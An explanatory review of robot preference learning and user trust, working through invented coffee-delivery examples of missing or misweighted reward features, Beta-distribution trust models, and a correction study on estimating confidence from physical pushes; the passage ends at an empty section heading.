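# How a Robot's Failure to Match Learned Preferences Affects Users' Trust

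## Learned preferences, features and trust

Some robots learn how their users want a job done instead of following a fixed program. In this approach, called preference learning or reward learning, the robot treats what a person does as evidence of what the person wants and adjusts its behaviour to fit. For example, a robot arm that has learned to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table might take the shortest route, over an open laptop, until its owner pushes it aside. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) use a similar scene in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* to study what the robot can learn from that push. Whether the owner will let the arm carry the next cup is a separate question, which research on trust addresses.

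### How a robot learns a preference

The arm picks a path by scoring the paths open to it. The score is its reward function, which in methods that learn on the spot is usually a weighted sum:

R(path) = θ₁Φ₁(path) + θ₂Φ₂(path) + …

Each Φ is a feature, a measurable aspect of the behaviour that the robot can take into account. Each θ is a weight, a number that sets how much that feature counts. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm carrying a cup has three features: the efficiency of the motion (the sum of squared speeds along the path), the cup's distance from the table, and its closeness to the laptop, which is zero outside a set radius and grows as the cup moves inward. Designers keep the list of features short because the robot has to learn from very little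 input, sometimes a single push.

In an invented example, a robot carrying coffee can take a direct path of 1.0 metre over a laptop or a detour of 1.4 metres around it. The robot subtracts one point per metre and 0.2 points for crossing the laptop. The direct path scores −1.2 and the detour −1.4, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop. If the laptop penalty were above 0.4, the robot would take the detour.

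A robot learns preferences by finding the right weights, which it can infer from demonstrations, corrections or comparisons. In a demonstration, the person guides the arm through the whole task. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had 12 people do this with a real arm and a cup of coffee, and the robot then estimated which weights would make such paths score well. In a correction, the person intervenes partway through, often with a push. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push, compares the features of the new path with those of the old one, and shifts its weights accordingly. In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours and picks the better one. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines all three in one method.

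A person and a robot may interpret any kind of input differently, because the person acts on their own sense of what matters in the task, while the robot interprets those actions through its own features. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that we shouldn't assume human and robot representations match by default. Neural networks that map camera images straight to actions need no list of features, but they have the same problem. They can learn to rely on irrelevant details that happened to accompany good behaviour in training (spurious correlations), and then fail when the surroundings change.

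### Three faults and a spill

At least three different faults could have sent the cup over the laptop, and the owner sees the same thing each time.

The mildest failure is a weight mismatch, in which the robot and its owner both take the laptop into account but the robot gives it too little weight, as in the example with the 0.2-point penalty. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) covers this case. The robot starts with one set of weights, the person has another in mind, and the person's pushes give the robot information about the difference. The robot can therefore learn a better weight from ordinary corrections.

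If the robot has no laptop feature at all, the direct path scores −1.0 and the detour −1.4, and the direct path stays ahead however small the penalty on length is. The owner still pushes the arm around the laptop. The robot can measure only that the push made the path longer, so if it assumes that every push reflects a preference about the features it has, it starts to learn that its owner likes long paths. This is unintended learning, a change in the learned preferences that the person did not mean to cause. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues show it with a person who pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, when the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The robot changes the weight on table distance, which is unrelated to the request, and its path begins to oscillate. As a remedy, they have the robot estimate a confidence, β, in how well its features explain the person's actions, and learn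 less from a push when β is low.

The remaining fault is a wrongly learned feature, where the robot measures closeness to the laptop but does so inaccurately. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues teach new features using "feature traces". The person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. A neural network learns a value that falls from about 1 to about 0 along each trace. If every trace leaves the laptop on the same side, the network has to extrapolate to the other side. The feature is even harder to learn when the laptop moves between teaching and use, and for that test they collected 40 traces instead of the 20 for simpler features.

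A missing feature and a wrongly learned one are both feature mismatches, but Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that a robot needs to tell them apart, because it must add a missing feature but get more data on a wrongly learned one. They treat this as an unsolved problem. An owner has even less information than the robot. She can't identify the cause after one cup, but after several she might notice that a push helped (wrong weights), that it helped only when the laptop was on the left (a badly learned feature), or that it didn't help and made the arm behave oddly elsewhere (a missing feature).

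Clumsy execution differs from these three faults because the reward function is correct. The robot knows about the laptop, values it properly and plans the detour, but the cup slides out of its gripper. Psychologists who classify human error call this a slip, meaning a right plan badly executed. They use "mistake" for carrying out a wrong plan, which is what the other three faults produce. A user who sees coffee on the keyboard can't easily tell which one happened. Bobu and Peng point out that the robot has a similar difficulty interpreting the user. When its features can't explain a push, it may be missing a feature, or the user's hand may just have been unsteady.

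### What it means to trust a robot

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed 30 ways of measuring trust in automated systems. Following Lee and See, they define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve the person's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. An experiment on trust therefore needs both a risk that something will go wrong and some uncertainty about what the robot will do. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, include these conditions in a proposed study of robots that learn household care tasks. The robot trains with a plastic knife and vitamins, then is tested with a sharp metal knife and bottles labelled as morphine, aspirin and antibiotics.

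Much of the field also borrows from a 1995 model of trust in organisations by Mayer and colleagues, which defines trust a little differently. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* quotes their definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. For the owner of the arm, that would mean leaving the room while it works. In the model, this willingness depends partly on the person's general readiness to trust and partly on their judgements of the other party's ability (skill and competence), benevolence (how far its motives align with one's own) and integrity (adherence to principles one finds acceptable).

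Kohn and colleagues note that people may not credit a machine with benevolence or integrity at all. Yet a reward function that leaves out the owner's laptop fits the definition of poor benevolence fairly well, since it creates a misalignment between what the robot pursues and what she wants, even if nobody intended it. An owner who thinks "it can't see the laptop" doubts the robot's ability, while one who thinks "it doesn't care about my things" doubts its benevolence. The same fault may cause both reactions, and a questionnaire about competence alone would miss the second.

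### Measuring trust, and why the measures disagree

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. The most cited is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, but researchers write their own questions more often than they use any published scale, according to Kohn and colleagues. Of the studies covered by *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of human-robot interaction research, 26.5% used custom questions, 20.6% used validated instruments, and 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) argues that nobody has tested the validity of most custom scales and that their results are hard to compare.

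The well-known scales also have problems. Jian's checklist treats trust and distrust as opposites on a single scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with AI systems and found two separate factors, so a person may score fairly high on both. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) averages four items adapted from the checklist, all worded positively ("I can trust the robot system"). If distrust is separate, that average doesn't measure it directly. Scales also differ in what they measure. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), participants estimate what percentage of the time the robot was reliable on one scale and report whether its movements made them uneasy on another. A robot arm that delivers every cup safely but always carries it over the laptop could do well on the first and badly on the second. A few instruments measure the components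 of trust separately. *Intent-Handover* (2025), a study of robots handing objects to people, has separate scores for competence, reliability and benevolence.

In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), participants could adjust a trust slider at any time while a robot grasped and stowed objects. This recorded changes in trust that a questionnaire at the end would have obscured. When participants were asked afterwards what had changed their trust, 85% of responses named accuracy or the placement of the objects. Two responses mentioned that the robot did not listen to commands, which was the closest any came to a complaint about ignored preferences.

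Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, gave 326 online participants $10 each and had them bet $2 at a time on either a robot's success or a fair coin. A participant who picks the robot presumably thinks it has at least an even chance of succeeding. The researchers multiplied the choice (+1 for the robot, −1 for the coin) by the participant's confidence from 1 to 5 to get a score between −5 and +5. They call this perceived reliability, the belief that the robot will succeed at its task. It is narrower than trust, because someone can expect a robot arm to deliver coffee and still not want it near their laptop.

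Finally, researchers observe how people rely on the robot, including whether they use it, follow its advice, and leave it alone or step in. Moorman and colleagues, for example, plan to count how often people press a red stop button. Some laboratories also measure heart rate, skin conductance or eye movements, though Kohn and colleagues advise against using heart rate and skin conductance as main measures until there is more validation.

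People's behaviour often doesn't match the trust they report. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), drivers who were more aware of the road situation reported similar trust to those who were less aware, but behaved differently. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that reported trust varied with the system's accuracy, while the behavioural measure varied only with the trust condition set beforehand. Timing may explain part of that difference, since the study recorded behaviour during each scenario and collected trust ratings afterwards. Other causes have little to do with trust. A busy person lets the machine carry on because she has no attention to spare, and someone facing a high risk takes over even from a machine she trusts.

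Trust researchers normally count an intervention as a sign of distrust. But when a robot learns from corrections, its owner also pushes it to teach it, and she may well do so because she expects it to learn. Researchers therefore can't tell distrust from teaching by counting pushes alone.

### When trust ought to fall

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do. Too little trust leads to disuse, where people switch off a system that would have helped them. Too much leads to misuse, such as relying on the system in situations its designers never meant it for. Misuse also includes continuing to rely on the system despite signs that it is unreliable, as *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* describes.

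A drop in trust after a failure may be warranted. If the arm has no feature for the laptop, it will carry the next cup over the keyboard too, so its owner is right to move the laptop first. An apology that persuaded her to stop would leave her worse off. If the arm had the feature but gave it the wrong weight, and her push corrected that, lasting suspicion would keep her from using a robot that now works well. Trust repair, which ranges from apologies to corrected behaviour, is worthwhile when the regained trust is warranted. Trust should also depend on the task, since doubts about this arm near electronics are no reason to keep it from handling laundry. An experiment that reports only a higher trust score after a repair therefore doesn't show whether the trust was warranted, because it omits what the robot could do by then.

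### From mismatch to continued use

The full argument that a learning failure costs a robot its user has five steps:

1. The robot's features or weights differ from the person's.
2. The robot acts against the person's wishes.
3. The person notices and settles on an explanation.
4. Trust changes.
5. The person goes on using the robot, uses it differently, or stops.

Research on robot learning supports the link from the first step to the second, but often only that link. *Unified Learning*, for instance, tested its method on a real robot with ten simulated humans, so the test could not measure users' trust. The first step also doesn't always lead to the second. For example, a missing laptop feature does no harm until somebody leaves a laptop in the way.

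Violette and colleagues showed people a robot that was supposed to throw away a disposable water bottle but threw away a reusable thermos instead, and 42% of participants considered this a success. A user who doesn't recognize a failure has no reason to trust the robot less, however badly its plan fits the instruction. Users who do recognize a failure may blame the robot's skill, its priorities or their own teaching.

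Whether people keep using a robot also depends on how well they think they can do the job themselves. Kohn and colleagues describe research in which operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds that confidence. Someone who cannot safely carry hot coffee may keep using a robot arm she distrusts, while a neighbour with steady hands may give it up after one fright. The outcome then affects trust. If the robot learns from its user, the outcome also affects the robot's learned preferences, because every correction changes the weights. An owner who stops using the arm also stops correcting it, so a weight that two more pushes would have fixed stays wrong.

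## What theory predicts when a feature is missing

Theories of robot learning predict which preferences a robot will infer when it lacks a feature, and how it will then act. Theories of trust predict how much a person will trust the robot after each success or failure. Together they predict most of the steps from a mismatch to continued use of the robot, but neither kind of theory covers the middle step, how a person explains a failure.

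### Inferring weights from choices

A robot that learns from people's choices needs an assumption about how people choose. If it assumed that they always pick the best option, one careless push could rule out the preference they actually hold. Many methods therefore use the Boltzmann model, in which people usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. The probability of choosing a path is proportional to exp(β × reward), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x:

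P(path) = exp(β × R(path)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R) over all available paths

R is the reward function, and β controls how closely choices follow it. Suppose two routes are worth −3 and −4 to someone. With β = 0, she picks each half the time. With β = 1, she picks the better one 73% of the time, and with β = 5, more than 99% of the time.

The robot uses the formula to infer the weights from the person's choice. It calculates how probable that choice would be under many possible sets of weights, and increases its belief in the sets that make the choice probable. A real arm could follow infinitely many paths, so the robot can't compute the sum exactly. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues replaced it with a sum over 1,500 sample paths when their robot learned from demonstrations. They say this shortcut works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

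Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so choices alone can't distinguish strong preferences from consistent choosing. The designer has to set the scale some other way. A robot can estimate this same β as its confidence, but many methods fix it in advance.

When β is fixed, a missing feature causes problems because the robot only compares its candidate weights with one another. It favors whichever candidate explains the choice best, even if all of them explain it badly.

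### A laptop that moves

An invented example shows where this leads. A robot carries coffee across a room, and its owner's true reward for a route is:

R = −length − 2 if the route crosses the laptop

The robot scores a route as −length − w × closeness, where closeness is 1 if the route passes close to the owner and 0 if not. It has no laptop feature. The weight on length is fixed at −1 to set the scale, and the robot has to learn w, the closeness penalty.

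In scene 1, the laptop is beside the owner. The short route passes both, and the detour passes neither. In scene 2, the owner has moved the laptop away from herself. The short route now crosses the laptop but stays far from her, while the detour avoids the laptop but passes her.

| Scene | Route | Length | Crosses laptop | Passes owner | Owner's reward | Robot's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
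| 1 | Short | 2 | Yes | Yes | −4 | −2 − w |
| 1 | Detour | 3 | No | No | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | Short | 2 | Yes | No | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | Detour | 3 | No | Yes | −3 | −3 − w |

The owner prefers the detour in scene 1. If her β is 1, she picks it in 73% of deliveries. The robot fits its penalty to those choices and gets w = 2, which makes the short route worth −4 in its model. Its scores for both routes now equal the owner's, so it predicts her choices as well as a robot with a laptop feature would, and nothing that happens in scene 1 can reveal the error.

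After the laptop moves, the robot scores the detour at −5 and the short route at −2, so it carries the coffee over the laptop. The owner wanted the detour, but the robot's model gave that choice a probability of less than 5%.

No other value of the penalty w would produce the right route in both scenes. The robot takes the detour in scene 1 only if w is above 1, and in scene 2 only if w is below −1, which would be a bonus for passing near the owner. If the robot had a laptop feature with too small a weight, any laptop penalty above 1 would fix both routes, and what the robot learned in one scene would carry over to the other.

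The effect of further teaching depends on the learning method. Suppose the robot pools equal numbers of choices from both scenes and keeps β at 1. The best compromise is then w = 0, so the robot ignores closeness, takes the short route in both scenes and crosses the laptop every time. The extra teaching has made it lose the correct behaviour it had in scene 1. If the robot can also adjust β, the best fit is β = 0, which models the owner as choosing at random.

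A robot that updates after every correction reverses itself instead. Under the update rule that Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues use, with a step size that changes w by 2 per correction, the deliveries go like this:

| Delivery | Scene | w before | Robot's route | w after any correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Over the laptop | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Over the laptop | −2 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | Detour | −2 |
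| 4 | 1 | −2 | Over the laptop | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Over the laptop | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | Detour | 2 |

The owner has corrected the robot four times in six deliveries, always for the same reason, and it now behaves as it did at the start. Halfway through, when w was −2, it would also travel almost two metres further to pass near her, which she never asked for.

### Misaligned representations

Bobu, Peng and colleagues give a general account of such failures in terms of representation, the information that a person or robot extracts from observations to judge a task. The owner's representation consists of length and the laptop, while the robot's consists of length and closeness, so the robot infers the wrong reward from the owner's sensible choice. Imitation learning, in which a robot copies actions without estimating a reward, has the same weakness, because the robot may tie the copied action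 to the wrong circumstances.

They want a robot's representation to contain everything that matters to the person, leave out what doesn't, take little human effort to learn, and make sense to people. The coffee robot lacks a feature that matters to its owner and has an irrelevant one that hides the problem. If length had been the robot's only feature, no closeness penalty could have explained the detour in scene 1, and the poor fit would have been visible from the start.

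The paper turns these requirements into a score. In words, it is:

alignment = −(smallest squared error when reconstructing the person's features from the robot's) − λ × (number of robot features)

The reconstruction must be linear, because a simple formula takes less human input to learn. The total error is the sum of the errors over all situations, and the designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra feature.

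In scene 1 alone, the coffee robot's error is zero, because it crosses the laptop exactly when it passes the owner. A test there would therefore miss the robot's failure in scene 2. Across the four routes in both scenes, the best linear formula estimates "crosses the laptop" as one-ninth of the length plus two-ninths of the closeness. Its error is 1.33, compared with 2 for always guessing "no laptop". Adding a laptop feature removes this error, so it improves the score as long as λ is below 1.33.

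Bobu, Peng and colleagues define the score but offer no practical way to maximise it. They describe a few studies that measured something similar. In one, the error was about a third as large with features that people taught a robot one at a time as with raw observations. When the learned features were noisy, the error was about as large as with raw observations, so a badly learned feature may bring little benefit.

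A longer feature list would be less likely to leave out the laptop, but it would also give the robot more ways to explain a choice by coincidence and dismiss the rest as noise. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues think only much more human input can solve this problem, because eventually no single set of weights will explain all the inputs, even if each can be explained separately. For the coffee robot, that input has to include deliveries with the laptop in different places.

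### How trust rises and falls

The theory so far explains only how mismatch leads to unwanted behaviour. To describe how behaviour affects trust, Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a model from Guo and Yang (2020), *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1 that follows a Beta probability distribution with two parameters, a and b. Each of the robot's successes adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. Mean trust is a ÷ (a + b). The starting values and the amounts added differ from person to person.

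Guo and Yang chose this form because it can reproduce three earlier findings: trust depends heavily on its level a moment before, failures usually affect it more than successes do, and it stabilises with repeated experience.

As an invented example, suppose an owner starts with a = 8 and b = 2, a success adds 1 to a, and a failure adds 3 to b. Her mean trust is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80. One failure cuts it to 8 ÷ 13, or 0.62, and she needs twelve successes in a row to return to 20 ÷ 25 = 0.80. With these increments, returning to a starting trust of t after one failure takes 3 × t ÷ (1 − t) successes, so someone who started at 0.50 would need three and someone who started at 0.90 would need 27. A second failure after the owner recovers would lower her trust less, from 0.80 to 0.71, because her record is longer by then.

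Over many deliveries, the starting values stop affecting trust. If the robot succeeds with probability r, mean trust settles at r ÷ (r + 3(1 − r)). For a robot that fails one time in five, mean trust settles near 0.57, below the robot's success rate of 0.80, because the owner weighs each failure three times as heavily as a success.

The coffee robot could easily have that failure rate. Suppose the laptop is beside the owner on four days out of five and somewhere else on the fifth. If the robot has learned w = 2 and then stops learning, it fails only on the fifth day, and trust settles near 0.57. Now suppose the owner corrects every failure and each correction again changes w by 2. On the fifth day the robot crosses the laptop, and her correction lowers w to 0. The next day the laptop is back beside her, but with w at 0 the robot doesn't take the detour. It crosses the laptop again, and her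 correction raises w back to 2. The robot now fails on two days out of five, and trust settles near 0.33. Trust would have been higher if the robot had stopped learning at w = 2, though a different step size or schedule would change the figures.

The model also connects trust to reliance. In Bhat and Shi's version, a person with trust t follows the robot's recommendation with probability t and otherwise decides for herself using the Boltzmann model. The total probability that she does what the robot recommends is therefore t + (1 − t) × q, where q is the probability that she would have picked the same option unaided. Suppose the coffee robot proposes the short route in scene 2 and waits for approval. With β = 1, the owner would pick that route unaided 27% of the time. At a trust level of 0.80 she approves it 85% of the time, so she often approves a route she wouldn't have chosen herself.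 After one failure, she approves it 72% of the time.

Guo and Yang tested the trust model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that they restricted to the same performance history. The model relied on each person's first ten trust ratings and then a new rating every ten trials. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Failures generally affected trust more than successes did.

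The model fits some people poorly. Guo and Yang call them "oscillators" if their trust swings sharply and "disbelievers" if it stays low whatever happens. The drones' failures were misjudgments about whether a threat was present, which are unrelated to anyone's preferences. The data therefore support the claim that seeing a failure lowers trust, but they don't show that a feature mismatch would have the same effect.

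### Judging outcomes instead of intentions

To apply the model to preferences, researchers need a definition of success that depends on what the person wants. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition based on reward. Their participants searched a simulated town for threats while a drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first, which was safer but slower. A recommendation counted as a success if following it brought a higher immediate reward than ignoring it. With this definition, the model predicted the trust of 45 participants with a typical error of 0.127. Bhat and Shi calculate the reward with the person's own weights and count ties as successes.

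By this standard, the coffee robot fails in scene 2 because the route it took was worth −4 to the owner and the other route was worth −3. It fails even though it followed its learned reward function exactly. In the model, this is how a mismatch can reduce trust.

But the comparison uses the actual outcome, which may differ from the expected one. Suppose the owner's laptop penalty of 2 reflects a one-in-ten chance of a spill with a penalty of 20. When nothing spills, the short route is worth −2 to her, which is better than the detour at −3. A robot that crosses the laptop every time therefore succeeds nine times in ten, and trust in it settles at 0.75. If the owner judged the robot's choices instead of their outcomes, she would count every crossing as a failure, and her trust would fall towards zero.

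Bad luck can also lower trust in a robot that shares its user's priorities. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated the town search with different weights for human and robot. Mismatched weights reduced trust when threats were common but made little difference when threats were rare. When human and robot were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched. The researchers attribute this to the robot maximising expected reward while the simulated human judged it on observed reward.

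The costs in their simulation show how this happens. Before weighting, deploying the armoured robot costs 10 in time, and meeting a threat without it costs 10 in health. For a person who puts a weight of 0.9 on health and 0.1 on time, deploying the armoured robot always costs 1. Going in without it costs her 9 if there is a threat, or 2.7 on average if 30% of sites contain one, so a robot with the same weights recommends deploying it. (This leaves out the scan that refines the estimate at each site.) At the 70% of sites without a threat, she sees that the advice wasted her time. A reckless robot that never recommended the armoured robot would look right at those sites, and the model predicts that she would trust it more.

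The simulated people followed the Beta model by design, so these results show only what the model implies. In the group's experiments with real participants, adapting to their priorities raised trust only when the robot started without a good estimate of those priorities.

*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) gives direct evidence that people consider more than outcomes. In an online game, 400 people could let a drone choose its destination or give up points to control it themselves. They first watched the drone's choices and results in a search task, then decided whether to delegate mapping and fire-fighting. The researchers told half of them that their partner was a robot and the other half that it was a person.

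Among the 200 people with a robot partner, ratings of the drone's capability and its willingness to take risks both helped predict trust. Delegation depended on whether the drone's attitude to risk matched the participant's own. People who preferred risky options delegated more to a drone that they thought liked risk, while cautious people delegated less to such a drone. Leaving perceived intention out of the statistical model of delegation decisions worsened its fit more than leaving out perceived capability.

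A tally of successes and failures can't represent that difference. But the "intention" in this study was an attitude to risk in a game played for points, so the result doesn't show how people react to a robot that lacks a feature. The coffee robot's owner might also infer the wrong intention in scene 2, where the arm is following a penalty it learned from her own choices. The Beta model records one failure whatever she concludes.

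### Robots that change, and failures they can't detect

Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the robot's ability is constant. A robot that learns from its user violates this assumption. Suppose the owner starts with a = 8 and b = 2 and sees 50 deliveries, ten of which fail. She now has a = 48 and b = 32, so her trust is 0.60. Someone then adds a laptop feature, and the robot never fails again. According to the model, her trust needs another 80 successful deliveries to return to its initial 0.80, because every old failure still counts in full. An owner who understood what had changed might regain her trust much faster.

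The model also treats performance as all-or-nothing and assumes that the person learns the result immediately. These assumptions suit a search with two options, where participants could see afterwards whether a threat had been present. Bhat and Shi note that success becomes harder to judge with more than two actions. A robot arm can take countless paths, and to judge the one it took, its owner would have to imagine how the others would have gone.

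Other trust models share some of these limits. *TIP* (2023), which extends the Beta model to teams of several people and robots, assumes that trust is a single number and that people report it truthfully to their teammates. A single number can't separate doubts about ability from doubts about benevolence. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a linear model of trust for a robot that clears a table. The model treats a person's intervention separately from a robot's failure, which could help with robots that learn from corrections. But it updates trust based on what happened in the task and has no term for why the person thinks it happened.

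A missing feature causes a further problem if the robot uses such a model to estimate its owner's trust. The robot judges whether each delivery succeeded by using the reward function it has learned. In scene 2 it scores the short route at −2 and the detour at −5, so it counts a trip over the laptop as a success. If it makes five such trips without learning in between, its estimate of her trust rises from 0.80 to 0.87, while her actual trust falls to 0.32. Bhat and Shi asked participants for a trust rating after every site, which would expose the gap. A household robot that never asks would keep carrying coffee over the laptop while its estimate of her trust rose.

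## Experiments with robots that lack a feature the user cares about

A coffee robot that evaluates each delivery using its learned reward will never detect that the reward is wrong. Its owner's pushes are better evidence, because if the robot's existing features don't explain them well, a feature may be missing. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) built an arm that makes this inference and asked people to correct it, sometimes on a feature it could measure and sometimes on one it couldn't. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended the method to demonstrations. The 2020 paper also reports the correction study, with the same number of participants and identical statistics, so the two papers appear to describe a single correction experiment, which shouldn't be counted twice.

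### Estimating confidence from a push

The method assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will push it down, because that is the easiest way to lower it. If she pushes it mostly sideways and it happens to drop a little, she probably wanted something else. After each push, the robot goes through five steps:

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and computes the features of the new path.
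2. It searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same feature values.
3. It compares the two pushes and estimates its confidence as β = k ÷ (2λ × (|u|² − |u*|²)). Here |u| is the strength of the actual push, |u*| is the strength of the smallest sufficient one, k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ is the cost of effort.
4. It converts β into a probability that its features explain the push, using a record of earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew.
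5. It changes its weights by the usual amount times a multiplier between 0 and 1, which is small when that probability is low.

In an invented example, a robot arm's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Let k = 2 and λ = 1. The arm's owner pushes the cup down with a strength of 2 and sideways with a strength of 0.2. A straight downward push of 2 would have changed the height just as much. The squared strengths of the two pushes are 4.04 and 4, a difference of 0.04, so β = 2 ÷ (2 × 0.04) = 25, and the robot learns that she wants the cup lower.

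Later she wants the cup further from her body, for which the arm has no feature. She pushes it sideways with a strength of 2, and her hand also presses it down with a strength of 0.5. A downward push of 0.5 would have produced the same height. The squared strengths are now 4.25 and 0.25, so β = 2 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.25. A robot with a fixed β would take this as a request for a slightly lower cup. Suppose that such a low β is nine times as common among unexplained pushes as among explained ones. Starting from even odds, the robot puts the probability that height explains the push at 10%, so it changes the weight by roughly a tenth of the usual amount. (The full multiplier also takes account of how plausible the new height is as something she wanted, compared with random variation around the planned path.)

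A person pushing the robot often changes several features by accident, so the robot estimates β separately for each one. It can then learn about one feature from a push without changing what it has learned about the others.

To build the record for step 4, the researchers had 12 people push a real robot arm as it carried a cup along a fixed path. The arm did not learn from the pushes. They told each person to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its angle, with one push per run. They then analysed the recorded pushes several times, with a different set of robot features each time. A push to straighten the cup counted as explained when the robot had an angle feature and as unexplained when it didn't. Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017) and close to zero for unexplained ones. The unexplained pushes still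 changed the features the robot had, so a robot that learns from every push draws wrong conclusions about those features.

This record would be hard to get in a home. The researchers knew the purpose of every push because they had assigned it, but an owner pushes without stating a purpose. Bobu and colleagues say they can't yet calibrate the method automatically, and that without this data its settings can profoundly affect how well it works. β also falls if an owner pushes at an awkward angle, even when the robot has the right feature, because the estimate can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people push.

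### The correction study

The main study had 12 participants from a university campus, six women and six men aged 18 to 30. Ten had a technical background, and none had used this arm before. In each of four tasks, the arm took a cup from the participant and put it on the table. It started every task with the wrong weights, carrying the cup too high in two tasks and holding it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each fault, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other.

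Each participant did all four tasks with two learning methods, in random order and without knowing how either worked. One method used a fixed β, so the arm learned fully from every push, while the other estimated β, so the arm learned less when its confidence was low. Participants had a practice round and then two recorded rounds for each task and method. When the feature was missing, the researchers also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes in the path.

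Before each task, participants saw the faulty path and then the path they were supposed to teach. This gave the researchers a known target to measure errors against, but it also meant that participants were teaching somebody else's preference. A person whose own laptop was under the cup might judge the same failure more harshly.

The researchers measured performance by regret and learning-path length. Regret is the difference between the features of the desired path and those of the path the arm took. Learning-path length is the total distance the weights move during learning, so it is high when they swing back and forth. In the six coffee deliveries of the earlier example, the closeness penalty went from 2 to −2 and back to 2, which is a learning path of 8 for a net change of zero.

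| Measure | Arm has the feature | Arm lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) |
| Learning-path length | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) |

Estimating β clearly reduced the damage when a feature was missing. The researchers also conclude that it does no harm when the features are adequate, but the evidence for that is weaker because a study of 12 people can easily miss a small harm.

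Without an angle feature, neither method can learn to hold a cup upright, so lower regret doesn't mean that the arm did what people wanted. Estimating β only keeps the arm from making the rest of its path worse when people push it to correct the angle.

Participants answered eight survey questions on a seven-point scale. Two were about whether the robot completed the task as they wanted, two about whether it understood how they wanted it done, and four about unintended learning, such as whether they had to undo their own corrections. They reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046). Their ratings of task completion (p = 0.348) and task understanding (p = 0.46) didn't differ significantly between the methods.

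Two details slightly weaken the survey result. The degrees of freedom given for the unintended-learning scale imply a p-value closer to 0.02, which would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The papers also report only one test per scale, without separating tasks with a missing feature from those without one.

### What the study leaves open about trust

None of the eight survey questions was about trust. The study supports the link from a feature mismatch to unwanted behaviour, and it shows that people notice the side effects when asked about them. It does not show whether participants would have trusted the arm less or declined to let it carry another cup. Their pushes aren't evidence either way, because the researchers had told them to push.

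Theory doesn't settle which method people would trust more, though the Beta model of trust suggests it would be the one that estimates β. In the earlier example, long-run trust was higher in a robot that stopped learning (0.57) than in one that kept changing its closeness penalty (0.33). A robot that recognized that it couldn't explain the owner's pushes would behave like the one that stopped learning.

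But the Beta model counts only successes and failures. An owner who pushes the arm away from her laptop and sees it take the same path the next day might conclude that it ignores her. A robot with a fixed β at least responds, even if it changes the wrong thing. Participants rated the robots equally on task understanding, which suggests that they didn't feel better understood by the more cautious one.

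The robot's response to a low β probably affects trust too. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification when it shares a task with someone, or discard the push and carry on when it is assisting someone. They didn't compare these responses with users. Discarding the push hides the problem from the owner, while she would at least learn from a question that the robot hadn't understood. Researchers could test how each response affects trust by repeating the four tasks with a trust scale and then letting participants choose whether to keep using the arm.

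### When the wrong feature fits

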